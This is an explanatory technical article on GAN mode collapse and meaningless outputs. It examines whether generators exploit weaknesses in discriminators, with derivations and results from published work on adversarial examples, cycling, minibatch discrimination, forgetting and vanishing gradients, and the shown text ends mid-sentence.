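# Repetitive and meaningless GAN outputs as exploitation of discriminator weaknesses

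## The GAN game, mode collapse and adversarial examples

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks trained together to produce new data, most often images, that resemble a set of examples. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method. The generator $G$ turns a vector of random numbers $z$ into an output $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes an input $x$, either a real example or a generated output, and estimates the probability that $x$ came from the real data. The discriminator learns to tell the two apart, and the generator learns to produce outputs that the discriminator scores as real.

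GAN training often fails visibly, with the generator repeating the same few images or producing patterns that depict nothing. One common explanation is that the generator has found a weakness in the discriminator and produces outputs that score well for reasons unrelated to their resemblance to the data. This idea borrows from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs optimised to make a network err. *Open Questions about Generative Adversarial Networks* (Odena, 2019) lists the relationship between GANs and adversarial examples among its questions.

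Diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise over many steps, have replaced GANs in much of image generation, but adversarial losses remain in use. *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs* (Lin, Huang and Liu, 2026) still studies stand-alone GANs, including StyleGAN2 and the newer R3GAN. Some developers also fine-tune diffusion models with a discriminator so that the models need only a few steps per image.

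### The objective and the updates

Both networks train on one quantity, the value function $V$:

$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of real data and $p_z$ is the distribution of the random vectors. The first term is high when the discriminator scores real data near 1. The second term, the only one the generator can affect, is high when the discriminator scores generated outputs near 0. Training adjusts the discriminator's weights to raise $V$ and the generator's weights to lower it, which makes this a minimax game.

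That second term causes trouble early in training, when the outputs are poor and the discriminator confidently rejects them. Suppose the discriminator computes a raw score $a$ and converts it into a probability $D$ with the logistic function. The slope of $\log(1-D)$ with respect to $a$ is then $-D$, so an output with $D = 0.01$ gives a slope of size 0.01, and the generator barely learns. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested that the generator minimise $-\log D(G(z))$ instead. Researchers call this the non-saturating loss. Its slope is $-(1-D)$, which has size 0.99 in the same case. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (Goodfellow, 2017) describes it as a heuristic whose only purpose is to keep the gradient strong for whichever network is losing.

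The original algorithm alternates between the two networks. It draws a batch of random vectors and a batch of real examples, adjusts the discriminator for $k$ gradient steps, then draws fresh random vectors and adjusts the generator for one step. The 2014 experiments used $k=1$. Training the discriminator to completion in every round would take too much computation, and on a finite dataset it would overfit. The 2016 tutorial recommends updating both networks simultaneously, one step each. Either way, each generator step improves the outputs against the current discriminator, which is only partly trained.

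As Goodfellow points out, the generator's loss does not refer directly to the training data, so everything the generator learns about the data comes through the discriminator. The generator is therefore updated in the same way whether the discriminator's feedback reflects the data or a mistake.

### What an optimal discriminator would do

Hold the generator fixed and write $p_g$ for the distribution of its outputs. At any single point $x$, the value function contributes $p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x) + p_g(x)\log(1-D(x))$. An expression of the form $a\log y + b\log(1-y)$ peaks at $y = a/(a+b)$, so the best possible discriminator is

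$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

The score is 1/2 when the data and the generator produce $x$ equally often, and 1/4 when the generator produces it three times as often as the data do. Substituting $D^*$ into the value function gives $-\log 4$ plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between $p_{\text{data}}$ and $p_g$. This measure of difference is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so against an optimal discriminator the generator does best only by reproducing the data distribution exactly.

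An optimal discriminator therefore gives a score of 0 to a meaningless pattern that the generator produces but the data never contain. It gives a score close to 0 to a single image that the generator repeats endlessly, because $p_g$ is much larger than $p_{\text{data}}$ there. A discriminator that scores either of these about as highly as real data is not optimal for the current generator.

Real discriminators can be expected to fall short of the ideal. The convergence proof of Goodfellow and colleagues assumes networks of sufficient capacity, a discriminator that reaches its optimum at every step, and updates to the distribution $p_g$ itself instead of to a network's weights. Practical training does not reliably meet any of these conditions. The formula also puts no constraint on $D$ where both $p_{\text{data}}$ and $p_g$ are zero. Goodfellow notes that training never visits such points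 and that the discriminator's behaviour there is undefined. Most possible arrangements of pixels are presumably of this kind, and a generator update can move outputs into them.

### Kinds of collapse

In mode collapse, the generator produces far fewer kinds of output than the data contain. A mode is a peak of the data distribution, which in practice means a recognisable kind of data, such as one digit in a set of handwritten digits. "Generative Adversarial Nets" (2014) called the problem "the Helvetica scenario" and warned that it arises when the generator is trained too much without updating the discriminator. "NIPS 2016 Tutorial: Generative Adversarial Networks" offers an explanation based on the order of the minimum and maximum in the game.

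In complete collapse, every $z$ gives essentially the same output. For example, a generator trained on photographs of dogs returns one picture of one dog. Goodfellow considers complete collapse rare but partial collapse common. A partially collapsed generator might produce many pictures that show the same dog from different angles, or that share a colour scheme or texture.

Mode dropping means that whole kinds of data never appear, as when a generator of handwritten digits never draws a 4. Many-to-one collapse means that many different $z$ give nearly the same output, so all ten digits may appear, but all the 4s look nearly the same. Lin and colleagues use the term for this loss of variety within a mode, and they argue that the usual remedies for mode dropping do not fix it.

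Their clearest evidence comes from a toy problem in which the data lie evenly along a ring in two dimensions. They measured recall, which is whether generated samples reach the different regions of the data, and coverage, the fraction of real samples that the generated distribution covers. A GAN with a gradient penalty, a training term that penalizes steep changes in the discriminator's output as its input changes, scored 0.948 on recall but only 0.372 on coverage. Its samples reached nearly every region of the ring but were concentrated in narrow arcs. The researchers then added a term that rewards the generator when a network can recover $z$ from the output. Recall barely changed, at 0.944, while coverage rose to 0.841. A generator can therefore pass a check for mode dropping and still lose most of the variety in its random input.

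The usual summary score for images is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures the distance between real and generated images using the means and covariances of their features from a pretrained classifier. Lower is better, and the score mixes image quality with diversity.

Because of that mixture, a good FID can hide a collapse. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Lin and colleagues report an FID of 3.185 and coverage of 0.780 for StyleGAN2 trained with data augmentation. A variant with an extra term meant to spread its outputs apart has a slightly better FID, 3.158, but coverage of only 0.52. That last figure should be treated with some caution, because it does not fit well with their description of all the methods' training curves as highly similar.

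### Adversarial examples and fooling inputs

The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They started from an image $x$ that a classifier $f$ labelled correctly, picked a wrong label $l$, and searched for the smallest change $r$ that produced it:

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

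The second condition keeps all $m$ pixel values in their legal range. On AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, the average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065, too little for a person to notice. The network labelled every altered image in the published examples an ostrich. Random changes are far less effective. On handwritten digits, optimised changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero, whereas random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but left the classifier right about half the time. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still defines an adversarial example in terms of a small, well-crafted change to a real example.

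*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the effect of such small changes to the roughly linear behaviour of neural networks. In a linear model with $n$ inputs whose weights have average magnitude $m$, shifting every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the output by $\epsilon m n$. With many thousands of pixels, this increase can be large even though no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$. The same linearity makes scores more extreme as inputs move away from the training data, so inputs that never resembled the data can also receive extreme scores.

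Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, bred images with an evolutionary algorithm that repeatedly mutated a population and kept the images a classifier scored highest. In fewer than 50 generations, runs that started from random pixels produced unrecognisable images that a digit classifier labelled with at least 99.99% confidence. AlexNet was harder to fool this way. After 20,000 generations, its median confidence for images evolved pixel by pixel was 21.59%, although 45 of the 1,000 classes had an image scoring 99% or more. An encoding that favours regular patterns, such as stripes and symmetries, raised the median to 88.11% in 5,000 generations. Using gradient ascent to increase the classifier's confidence also produced mostly unrecognisable images that it labelled with 99.99% confidence.

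These are fooling inputs, meaningless inputs that a network scores with high confidence. An adversarial example is close to an original input that the network classified correctly, so one can identify exactly which small change caused the error. A fooling input has no such original and is far from the data, where training may never have taught the network the right answer.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried to correct this weakness through a process that resembles the alternating training of a GAN. They added a class for the fooling images, trained a new network on the enlarged dataset, and evolved new images against it. This failed for digits, where evolution still found unrecognisable images with confidence scores of 99.99% after 15 rounds. For ImageNet, the large photograph collection on which AlexNet was trained, a single round cut the median confidence for fooling images from 88.1% to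 11.7%. The researchers suspected that their evolved patterns are easier to tell from photographs than from digits. Retraining on fooling images therefore works in some cases, but there is no general guarantee that a discriminator will lose all its weaknesses if it keeps training on its generator's outputs.

### The exploitation hypothesis

A generator update exploits the current discriminator if it raises that discriminator's score for the outputs without making the outputs more like the data. The exploitation hypothesis holds that updates of this kind produce the repetitive and meaningless outputs of GANs. To count as a case of it, an output has to earn a yes on each of these:

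1. Does the current discriminator accept the output?
2. Did optimisation against that discriminator produce the acceptance?
3. Is the output unlike the data?

A strange image is evidence of exploitation only if the discriminator accepted it, and people often don't check this because the strangeness itself looks like evidence. If the discriminator scores a patch of static at 0.01 and real images at 0.9, the generator has simply failed to learn. Acceptance has to be judged against the scores of real images rather than a fixed threshold, because in the ideal end state every image, real or generated, scores 1/2. The scores also have to come from the discriminator as it was when the image was generated, since a later version may reject what an earlier one accepted.

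A network can also accept meaningless inputs that were not optimised to fool it. In an appendix to their paper on adversarial examples, Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 samples of Gaussian noise to a digit classifier. The network assigned some digit a probability above one half in 98.35% of cases, with an average confidence of 92.8% on those mistakes. This was partly because the output layer forced the network to divide its probability among the ten digits. With an independent yes-or-no output for each digit, which is closer to how a discriminator works, the error rate was still 68%.

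Optimising the noise makes a clear difference when the goal is a particular class. On CIFAR-10, none of the plain noise that fooled the classifier was classified as an airplane, but a single gradient step towards "airplane" succeeded 24.7% of the time. A network that had learned to reject Gaussian noise without error could still be fooled by noise that had taken one gradient step. These networks were classifiers, however. A discriminator is trained on generated outputs labelled as generated, so it could accept random noise much less often, and that rate has to be measured for each discriminator.

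It is easy to judge whether a meaningless pattern resembles the data, but harder to judge a repeated output. A single sharp picture of a dog may be a good sample, even though a collection of ten thousand copies of it is unlike the data. A memorised sample reproduces a training item exactly or nearly. The discriminator may well accept it, and optimisation may well have produced it, but even if it is unwanted, it does not count as exploitation because it resembles the data as closely as an output can.

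## Why one repeated output can satisfy the discriminator

A discriminator with fixed weights gives the ten-thousandth copy of a picture the same score as the first. It scores each input separately, and the generator's loss is an average of those scores, so no term in the loss rewards variety. A repeated output can therefore score well even if the discriminator scores the picture accurately. Mode collapse may also involve discriminator error, depending on how the two networks respond to each other during training.

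### The best reply to a fixed discriminator

Suppose the discriminator stops learning and the generator trains to completion against it. The generator's loss is an average of terms that each depend on a single output, so it is lowest when every $z$ produces the output that the discriminator scores highest. That output is the same for every $z$.

$$G^*(z) \in \arg\max_x D(x) \quad \text{for every } z$$

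Barnett (2018), in *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*, proves this for any continuous discriminator on a closed and bounded data space, such as images with pixel values between 0 and 1. Those conditions guarantee that a highest score exists. According to Barnett, several earlier papers had asserted the result without proof. If a single input has the top score, the best generator produces only that input, which is complete collapse. If several inputs tie, the generator can produce them in any proportions, and the discriminator's scores don't favour the proportions in the data.

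Suppose a dataset has two equally common kinds of item, A and B, and the discriminator scores A at 0.60 and B at 0.55. Under the non-saturating loss, the generator's loss is $-\log 0.60 = 0.511$ for an A and $-\log 0.55 = 0.598$ for a B. A generator that produces both equally often has an average loss of 0.554. One that produces only A has a loss of 0.511, so the generator lowers its loss by no longer producing B, which is half of the data. Producing only A would still give the lowest loss if A scored just 0.001 higher than B.

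These scores can be correct. The formula for the optimal discriminator gives exactly these scores when the generator's outputs are 33% A, 41% B and 26% something that never occurs in the data. This generator produces too little of both A and B, but the shortage of A is larger, so A correctly gets the higher score. The problem arises when the generator corrects this small shortage of A by ceasing to produce B at all.

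Goodfellow explains mode collapse through the order of the two optimisations. In the intended game, $\min_G \max_D V$, the generator is chosen first and the discriminator is then optimised against it. If the generator produces only A, the optimal discriminator scores A at 1/3 and B at 1, which gives $V = -0.955$. A balanced generator gives $V = -\log 4 = -1.386$, which is the better result because the generator is trained to minimise $V$.

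In the reversed game, $\max_D \min_G V$, the discriminator moves first and the generator then produces whatever scores highest. In the example, the discriminator does best by scoring everything at 1/2, because any input it scored higher would become the generator's only output. The value is again $-1.386$, but now both the balanced generator and the one that produces only A achieve it. Barnett shows that this holds for any data distribution on a closed and bounded space. Reversing the order leaves the value of the game unchanged, but a generator that achieves it is no longer guaranteed to have learned the data.

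Gradient training does not clearly follow either order. Goodfellow says that researchers hope it will behave like the intended game, but that it often behaves like the reversed one. He also argues against blaming the Jensen–Shannon divergence for mode collapse. GANs that approximate a divergence that heavily penalises missing modes also collapse, and generators often end up with fewer modes than the Jensen–Shannon divergence would favour.

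### Cycling between modes

When the discriminator in the example retrains against a generator that produces only A, its optimal scores are $0.5/(0.5+1) = 1/3$ for A and $0.5/(0.5+0) = 1$ for B. The generator's best response is then to produce only B. The discriminator retrains, the scores swap, and the generator returns to A. This cycle can continue forever, even though the discriminator is optimal at the start of every generator update.

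The cycle arises because the generator moves all the way to its best reply before the discriminator is updated. Suppose the generator produces 60% A and 40% B. The optimal scores are then 0.45 for A and 0.56 for B. A small shift towards B reduces the imbalance, but the full best reply makes the generator produce only B. This suggests training the discriminator close to its optimum and moving the generator in small steps. Barnett notes that this can bring back the weak gradients of the original loss. Goodfellow favours a strong discriminator in principle, but reports that taking several discriminator steps per generator step does not usually bring a clear improvement.

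Small steps do not guarantee convergence either. Goodfellow illustrates this with a game in which one player controls a number $x$ and tries to lower $xy$, while the other controls $y$ and tries to raise it. The equilibrium is at $x = y = 0$. If both players follow their gradients simultaneously with infinitely small steps, then

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -y, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x,$$

and the pair $(x, y)$ circles the equilibrium at a constant distance. With steps of finite size it spirals outward. At a learning rate of 0.1, for example, 100 simultaneous steps increase the distance from the equilibrium by about 64%. The game is much simpler than a GAN, and Goodfellow notes that no theory settles whether GAN training should converge. It does show that two players can each improve against the other at every step and still get nowhere.

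Cycling also appears in small GANs. In *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016) trained one on points from several clusters in a plane. The generator produced points from one cluster at a time and moved to another whenever the discriminator learned to reject the current one.

Their remedy also tests this explanation. An ordinary generator update treats the discriminator as fixed, whereas an unrolled update simulates $k$ further steps of discriminator learning and computes the generator's gradient through all of them, so it accounts for how the discriminator would respond. If the discriminator in the A and B example responds optimally, the generator's loss is $-\log(1/3) = 1.099$ when it produces only A and $-\log(1/2) = 0.693$ when it produces both equally, so dropping B now raises its loss. If collapse comes from ignoring the discriminator's response,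 even a partial simulation should reduce it.

Unrolling a few of the discriminator's training steps noticeably reduces mode dropping, at least on small problems. Goodfellow recounts that ten or fewer steps were enough, although fully training the discriminator takes tens of thousands, and that the unrolled GAN recovered all the clusters in a two-dimensional dataset. At the time, nobody had scaled the method to ImageNet.

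In *Overcoming Mode Collapse with Adaptive Multi Adversarial Training*, Mangalam and Garg later tested GANs on synthetic datasets at five levels of difficulty, counting a generator as collapsed if it dropped more than a quarter of the modes. With plain stochastic gradient descent, a standard GAN collapsed at every level. With Adam, an optimiser that averages gradients over past steps, it collapsed from the third level onwards. Unrolling helped here too, as the unrolled GAN learned all the modes up to the fourth level with either optimiser, but it collapsed at the fifth.

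"Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks" also uses Stacked MNIST, which places three handwritten digits in the colour channels of one image to give 1,000 possible combinations. A standard GAN covered 628 of these on average, and an unrolled GAN covered 817. DCGAN, a convolutional design, covered 850 without unrolling. Updating the generator without accounting for the discriminator's response is therefore one cause of mode dropping, but the choice of network can matter about as much.

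### What separate scores leave out

Retraining the discriminator lowers the score of an overproduced output, but it does not push the copies apart. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016) describes how this sustains a collapse. When many outputs are already similar, the discriminator's gradients at those outputs point in similar directions. Each gradient is computed separately, so nothing coordinates them, and the outputs all move toward the same high-scoring point. The discriminator then learns to reject that point, but identical outputs receive identical gradients, so they move together to another point.

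Their solution, minibatch discrimination, lets the discriminator compare the items in a batch. It takes the features that an intermediate layer computes for item $x_i$ and multiplies them by a learned array of weights to get a matrix $M_i$. For each row $b$ of that matrix, it measures how close items $i$ and $j$ are:

$$c_b(x_i, x_j) = \exp\left(-\|M_{i,b} - M_{j,b}\|_1\right), \qquad o(x_i)_b = \sum_{j=1}^{n} c_b(x_i, x_j)$$

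The closeness $c_b$ is 1 for identical items and near 0 for very different ones. Every item's sum is therefore 100 in a batch of 100 copies, but close to 1 if the 100 items are far apart by this measure. The discriminator computes the sums separately for real and generated batches and passes them to its next layer. It still gives each item its own score, but that score can now depend on how similar the item is to the rest of its batch.

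Salimans and colleagues tested the components of their method on CIFAR-10 with the Inception score, which is high when a pretrained classifier assigns each image confidently to a class and the images cover many classes. Removing the minibatch features caused a very large drop in the score, larger than removing the class labels from training. The score combines image quality with variety, so the drop does not isolate the effect on collapse, but the researchers report that every model with even a partial collapse scored relatively low. Goodfellow adds that small changes to the definition of the features sharply reduce performance, so seeing a whole batch apparently helps only if the discriminator measures similarity in a suitable way. He recommends copying the original code.

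PacGAN, which Lin, Khetan and colleagues introduced in 2018, takes a simpler approach. Its discriminator receives several items at once, either all real or all generated, and gives one score per group. In the A and B example with groups of two, a quarter of real pairs are AA, while a generator that produces only A always gives AA. The optimal score for AA is $0.25/(0.25+1) = 0.2$, lower than the 1/3 for a single A.

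Pairing can stop the cycle only if the discriminator generalises from one kind of pair to another. If it learned a separate score for every possible pair, it would score BB at 1 as long as the generator produced only A, and switching entirely to B would again be a best reply. But two real photographs of dogs, or of cats, are almost never identical, so a discriminator that learns to reject identical dogs may also reject identical cats, which would make switching between kinds useless. Minibatch discrimination builds the comparison between images into the network, whereas PacGAN leaves the discriminator to learn it.

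Feature matching, another approach from Salimans and colleagues, trains the generator to match the average of the discriminator's intermediate features over real data, instead of raising the discriminator's score. This is meant to keep the generator from overtraining on the current discriminator. If some feature is 1 for A and 0 for B, its average over the data is 0.5, so producing only A no longer satisfies the objective, but repeating a single output with a value of 0.5 would. Training the features makes this harder, since the discriminator keeps learning features that separate real data from generated data, but matching a limited set of averages does not guarantee variety.

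Separate scores can also make a lost mode harder to recover. Li, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Adversarial Networks*, examine the generator's gradient when the discriminator is optimal. Under the non-saturating loss, each output $x$ contributes in proportion to

$$\frac{\nabla D(x)}{D(x)},$$

which is the slope of the discriminator's score relative to its height. Suppose the generator has lost mode B but occasionally produces something close to it. The optimal discriminator scores that whole neighbourhood near 1, so the slope is almost flat and the contribution is tiny. Outputs around the overproduced mode A lie on steeper slopes and dominate the average over the batch. The rare output near B is good, but it has almost no influence on the weights that determine the other outputs.

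This complicates the simple picture of cycling. The generator's best reply may be to move everything to B, but a gradient update uses only the slopes at its current outputs. If those slopes do not lead towards B, the generator can stay where it is. Li and colleagues have the discriminator average learned features over a batch and score the batch as a whole. Every output then shares one weighting factor, so an output near B is less likely to lose its influence. They report much better mode coverage on synthetic and real data, particularly in networks without batch normalisation, which itself shares information across a batch. They acknowledge that their gradient analysis is not rigorous.

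### How small a set of outputs can fool every discriminator of a given size

Even a well-trained discriminator can detect only so much missing variety, because it has a limited number of weights. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) quantify this limit in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets*. They consider a class $\mathcal{F}$ of discriminators with $p$ parameters, in which a small change to the parameters changes the output by at most $L$ times as much. They replace the logarithm in the value function with a function $\phi$ that takes values between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$ and has slope at most $L_\phi$. The distance $d_{\mathcal{F},\phi}(\mu, \nu)$ between distributions $\mu$ and $\nu$ is the largest advantage that any discriminator in the class can have in separating them, compared with one that scores everything at 1/2.

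Let $\mu$ be the data distribution, and let $\hat{\mu}$ be the distribution that picks at random from $m$ fixed samples of $\mu$. The theorem gives a universal constant $c$ such that if

$$m \geq \frac{c\,p\,\Delta^2 \log(L L_\phi\, p/\epsilon)}{\epsilon^2},$$

then, with probability at least $1 - \exp(-p)$,

$$d_{\mathcal{F},\phi}(\mu, \hat{\mu}) \leq \epsilon.$$

Therefore, no discriminator in the class gains an advantage greater than $\epsilon$ against a generator that produces only those $m$ items.

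The proof starts from one fixed discriminator, whose average score over $m$ random samples is very likely to be close to its average over the whole distribution. The probability of a large gap shrinks exponentially as $m$ grows. The number of meaningfully different discriminators grows exponentially with $p$, up to a logarithmic factor, so a sample size roughly proportional to $p \log p$ is enough for the two averages to be close for all of them at once.

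The bound does not depend on the number of different kinds of data or the size of the training set. Because $\mu$ is the full data distribution, giving the discriminator more real examples does not remove the limit. A larger discriminator can raise the number of items the generator needs, but only roughly in proportion to the discriminator's number of parameters.

The theorem concerns a large collection of outputs that looks varied but still omits most of the distribution, so it does not explain a generator that collapses to one dog, or ten. For a discriminator with a million parameters, the expression contains a factor of a million, which $1/\epsilon^2$ increases further. The theorem shows that such a collection exists, but not that gradient training finds it. Researchers have looked for this kind of limited variety in trained generators by counting near-duplicates among their samples.

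### Forgetting

The explanations so far apply even to a discriminator that is as good as its size and current training task allow. Other research suggests that real discriminators also forget things they have learned. Catastrophic forgetting is the abrupt loss of performance on an earlier task when a network trains on a new one. Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018), in *On Catastrophic Forgetting and Mode Collapse in GANs*, argue that GAN training is prone to it, because every generator update changes what the discriminator has to separate from the real data, and earlier outputs drop out of its training.

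In one experiment, a small GAN was trained on eight clusters arranged in a circle, using plain stochastic gradient descent. The discriminator gave higher scores to points further from the current outputs, whether or not those points were near real data. At times it scored generated points on one side of the circle above real points on the other. The gradients at the generated points all had roughly the same direction, so the outputs moved round the circle as a group instead of spreading out. At step 20,000 both networks were very similar to their state at step 3,000.

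In one experiment on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, researchers plotted the discriminator's score along a random straight line through each real image. Moving away from the image in either direction adds noise, so a good discriminator's score should peak at the image itself. With plain gradient descent, the score instead rose or fell steadily over a large range around every real image, so noisier versions on one side scored higher than the original. This pattern appeared in all ten runs. In one run, the score fell in the chosen direction at step 100,000 but rose in the same direction at step 200,000.

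Thanh-Tung and Tran isolate the cause in a one-dimensional example, where the real data are a single point at zero and the generator also produces a single point. They prove that the discriminator that best separates the two current points is monotonic, so its score rises from the generated point to the real one and keeps rising beyond it. The generator follows this slope past the real point, the discriminator's slope reverses, and the two models oscillate. When they kept one old generated point in the training data, the discriminator developed a peak at zero and training became much more stable. One old point is enough in one dimension, but the number of stored samples needed to describe past outputs grows exponentially with the dimension, so this remedy does not carry over to images.

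Mangalam and Garg measured forgetting and collapse together on Stacked MNIST. At each epoch, they counted the digit combinations that the generator produced. They also trained a small classifier to recognise the combinations in real images, using features from the discriminator's penultimate layer. As a control, they trained the same classifier on features from a discriminator with random weights. In an ordinary GAN, the classifier's accuracy fell almost to the control's level, and the generator then collapsed completely.

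That order fits the idea that forgetting causes collapse, but the features could also deteriorate because variety is already falling. A generator with little variety is easy to reject, so the discriminator may need fewer features to recognise its outputs. Mangalam and Garg therefore also tested a method that monitors the discriminator's scores on a few stored real examples and adds another discriminator when one of those scores becomes unusually high. They treat a high score as a sign that the generator has neglected that example's mode. Each discriminator can then specialise in some of the modes. DCGAN's coverage rose from 850 combinations to all 1,000 with this method, and the features remained informative. However, the extra discriminators also add capacity, so the improvement may not come entirely from less forgetting.

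Simple forms of memory have had mixed results. Thanh-Tung and Tran found that Adam, whose running averages preserve some information from earlier steps, kept the gradients much more stable on the eight clusters. On MNIST with Adam, though, the digit that a given $z$ produced still changed during training. Mangalam and Garg report that Thanh-Tung and Tran's remedies performed worse than an ordinary DCGAN on CIFAR-10.

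### Sharp maxima around the training data

Collapse can also occur when the discriminator does not forget. Thanh-Tung and Tran found that in GANs with better and more varied samples, the discriminator's score peaked at the real training images throughout training, and that the width of the peaks mattered. A wide peak attracts generated outputs from a large surrounding region, while a narrow one attracts only outputs that are already very close. Wide peaks in different places pull outputs in different directions.

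The evidence comes from a GAN with a gradient penalty, trained on MNIST at two penalty strengths. With the weaker penalty, the discriminator's scores peaked sharply at the training images and fell to near 0 at nearby points. The regions between the peaks were flat, with almost no gradient. The generator therefore had no slope to follow towards most real images, and mild mode collapse appeared. The stronger penalty produced wider peaks and more varied samples.

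Here the discriminator has overfitted and wrongly rejects plausible images that are not in the training set. The evidence is suggestive but limited. The plots show the score along only one random line through each image, in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and collapse was judged by eye. Changing the penalty also alters more than the width of the peaks, so the comparison does not prove that width alone made the difference.

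### How collapse spreads across $z$

The discriminator's gradient acts on individual outputs, but the generator cannot move them individually, because the same weights produce all of them. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, study this kind of coupling with path kernels. For a network $f$ with weights $\Theta_t$ at time $t$, the gradient kernel compares two inputs by how they depend on the weights:

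$$K_t(x, x') = \langle \nabla_\Theta f(x, \Theta_t),\; \nabla_\Theta f(x', \Theta_t) \rangle$$

A large value means that changing the weights to alter the output for $x$ also alters the output for $x'$. The path kernel adds up this similarity over all of training. In 2020 Domingos showed that the output of a network trained by gradient descent with infinitely small steps is its initial output plus a sum of corrections from the training examples, weighted by the path kernel. Guo and colleagues extend the result to the random batches and finite learning rates of practical optimisers, including Adam.

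The same reasoning applies to one generator update. With $B$ random vectors $z_1, \dots, z_B$ in the batch and a small learning rate $\eta$, plain gradient descent on the non-saturating loss changes the output for any $z$ by approximately

$$\Delta G(z) \approx \frac{\eta}{B} \sum_{j=1}^{B} K(z, z_j)\, \nabla_x \log D(G(z_j)).$$

Here $K$ is a matrix because the output has many pixels. The gradient on the right equals $\nabla D / D$, which Li and colleagues found to be tiny near a missed mode. The discriminator determines how strongly it pulls on each output in the batch, and the kernel determines how much that pull also changes the outputs at other values of $z$, including values outside the batch.

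If $K(z, z_j)$ is large and similar for most pairs, a strong pull on a few outputs moves nearly all outputs the same way. This can turn a local attraction towards A into a collapse of the whole generator. If $K$ is small between different regions of $z$, one region can move towards A while another stays at B. If two values of $z$ give nearly the same output, and those outputs depend on the weights in nearly the same way, the next update will change both outputs almost identically. This would help explain why many-to-one collapse is hard to reverse.

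Guo and colleagues contrast this with diffusion models, whose corrections are tied to particular noise levels. GAN training is more globally coupled, which they suggest offers a way to understand mode collapse. The experiments they summarise examine how kernels and features develop in trained networks, not whether a particular kernel predicts collapse. One could test this by measuring $K$ between pairs of random vectors before a collapse and checking whether the outputs for the pairs with the largest values converge first.

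### Which mechanisms require a mistake

Cycling can occur even if the discriminator's only fault is that its scores are out of date. In the A and B example, every discriminator is optimal for the generator it was trained against, and its scores become wrong only once the generator moves. The weak gradient near a missed mode also arises with an optimal discriminator, because it scores each sample correctly but in isolation. The coupling across $z$ is a property of the generator and can spread the effects of both good and bad feedback.

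In the theorem on limited support, the $m$ repeated items are all real examples, so the error is in how often they occur, not how they look. An ideal discriminator would give these items very low scores, but one with $p$ parameters cannot do this reliably.

Forgetting is harder to classify. When the generator abandons B for A, the discriminator is right to raise B's score to 1, even if it scored B low a moment earlier, so a change in a point's score does not prove that the discriminator has made a mistake. Thanh-Tung and Tran's stronger evidence is that discriminators scored some generated points above real ones and noisy digits above clean ones. A generator could exploit these errors about individual inputs. At sharp maxima, the discriminator errs in the opposite direction by rejecting alternatives that would have added variety.

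A generator can thus exploit the discriminator even if the discriminator misjudges no single image. If the generator stops producing B and produces only A, its average score rises from 0.575 to 0.60 and its outputs as a whole become less like the data, yet every A may be an excellent sample. Repetition alone is therefore weak evidence that a generator has found something like an adversarial example.

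## Which meaningless outputs the discriminator accepts

Meaningless outputs seem to be better evidence of exploitation than repeated ones, but only if the discriminator accepts them. A meaningless output that the discriminator accepts can look the same as one it confidently rejects, so one has to check its scores.

### Garbage that the discriminator rejects

A discriminator can become so accurate that the generator learns almost nothing from it. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, trace this to how few dimensions the images occupy. A generator that turns 120 random numbers into a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels produces 49,152 pixel values, but its outputs lie in a thin region of at most 120 dimensions. Real images also seem to occupy a thin region. Two such regions usually miss each other, or cross in a set so small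 that neither distribution ever produces a point in it, just as two curves drawn at random in a room almost never touch.

A perfect discriminator then exists. It scores 1 on and around the real data and 0 on and around the generated outputs. Because the score is constant in each neighbourhood, its gradient is zero at almost every output. Real discriminators only approximate this. Suppose one differs from the perfect discriminator by less than $\epsilon$, counting errors in both the score and its slope, and let $M$ bound how strongly the generator's outputs respond to its weights $\theta$. Arjovsky and Bottou prove that, under the original loss,

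$$\left\|\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]\right\| < M\,\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}.$$

The gradient therefore vanishes as the discriminator approaches perfection, however bad the outputs are.

To check this, they trained a DCGAN for 1, 10 and 25 passes through the data, froze the generator each time, and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The discriminator's accuracy reached 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 steps, even against the generator trained for 25 passes, whose samples were very good. In the best case, the generator's gradient shrank by five orders of magnitude within 4,000 steps. A discriminator can therefore reject good and bad outputs equally well, so its confident rejection is weak evidence about image quality.

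The non-saturating loss avoids the vanishing gradient but can make the generator's updates unstable. Its gradient depends on $\nabla D/D$, whose numerator and denominator are both close to zero when the discriminator is nearly perfect. If the remaining errors in the two are independent random noise, the updates follow a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean or variance. Arjovsky and Bottou concede that independence is too strong an assumption, so they also measured the gradients. These grew quickly and became noisier as the discriminator trained, and updating with them clearly lowered sample quality. A generator can therefore get worse under this loss while the discriminator rejects everything it produces.

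Another of their results suggests that accepted garbage requires a discriminator error. If the real and generated distributions have overlapping densities and the discriminator is optimal, a non-saturating update follows the gradient of

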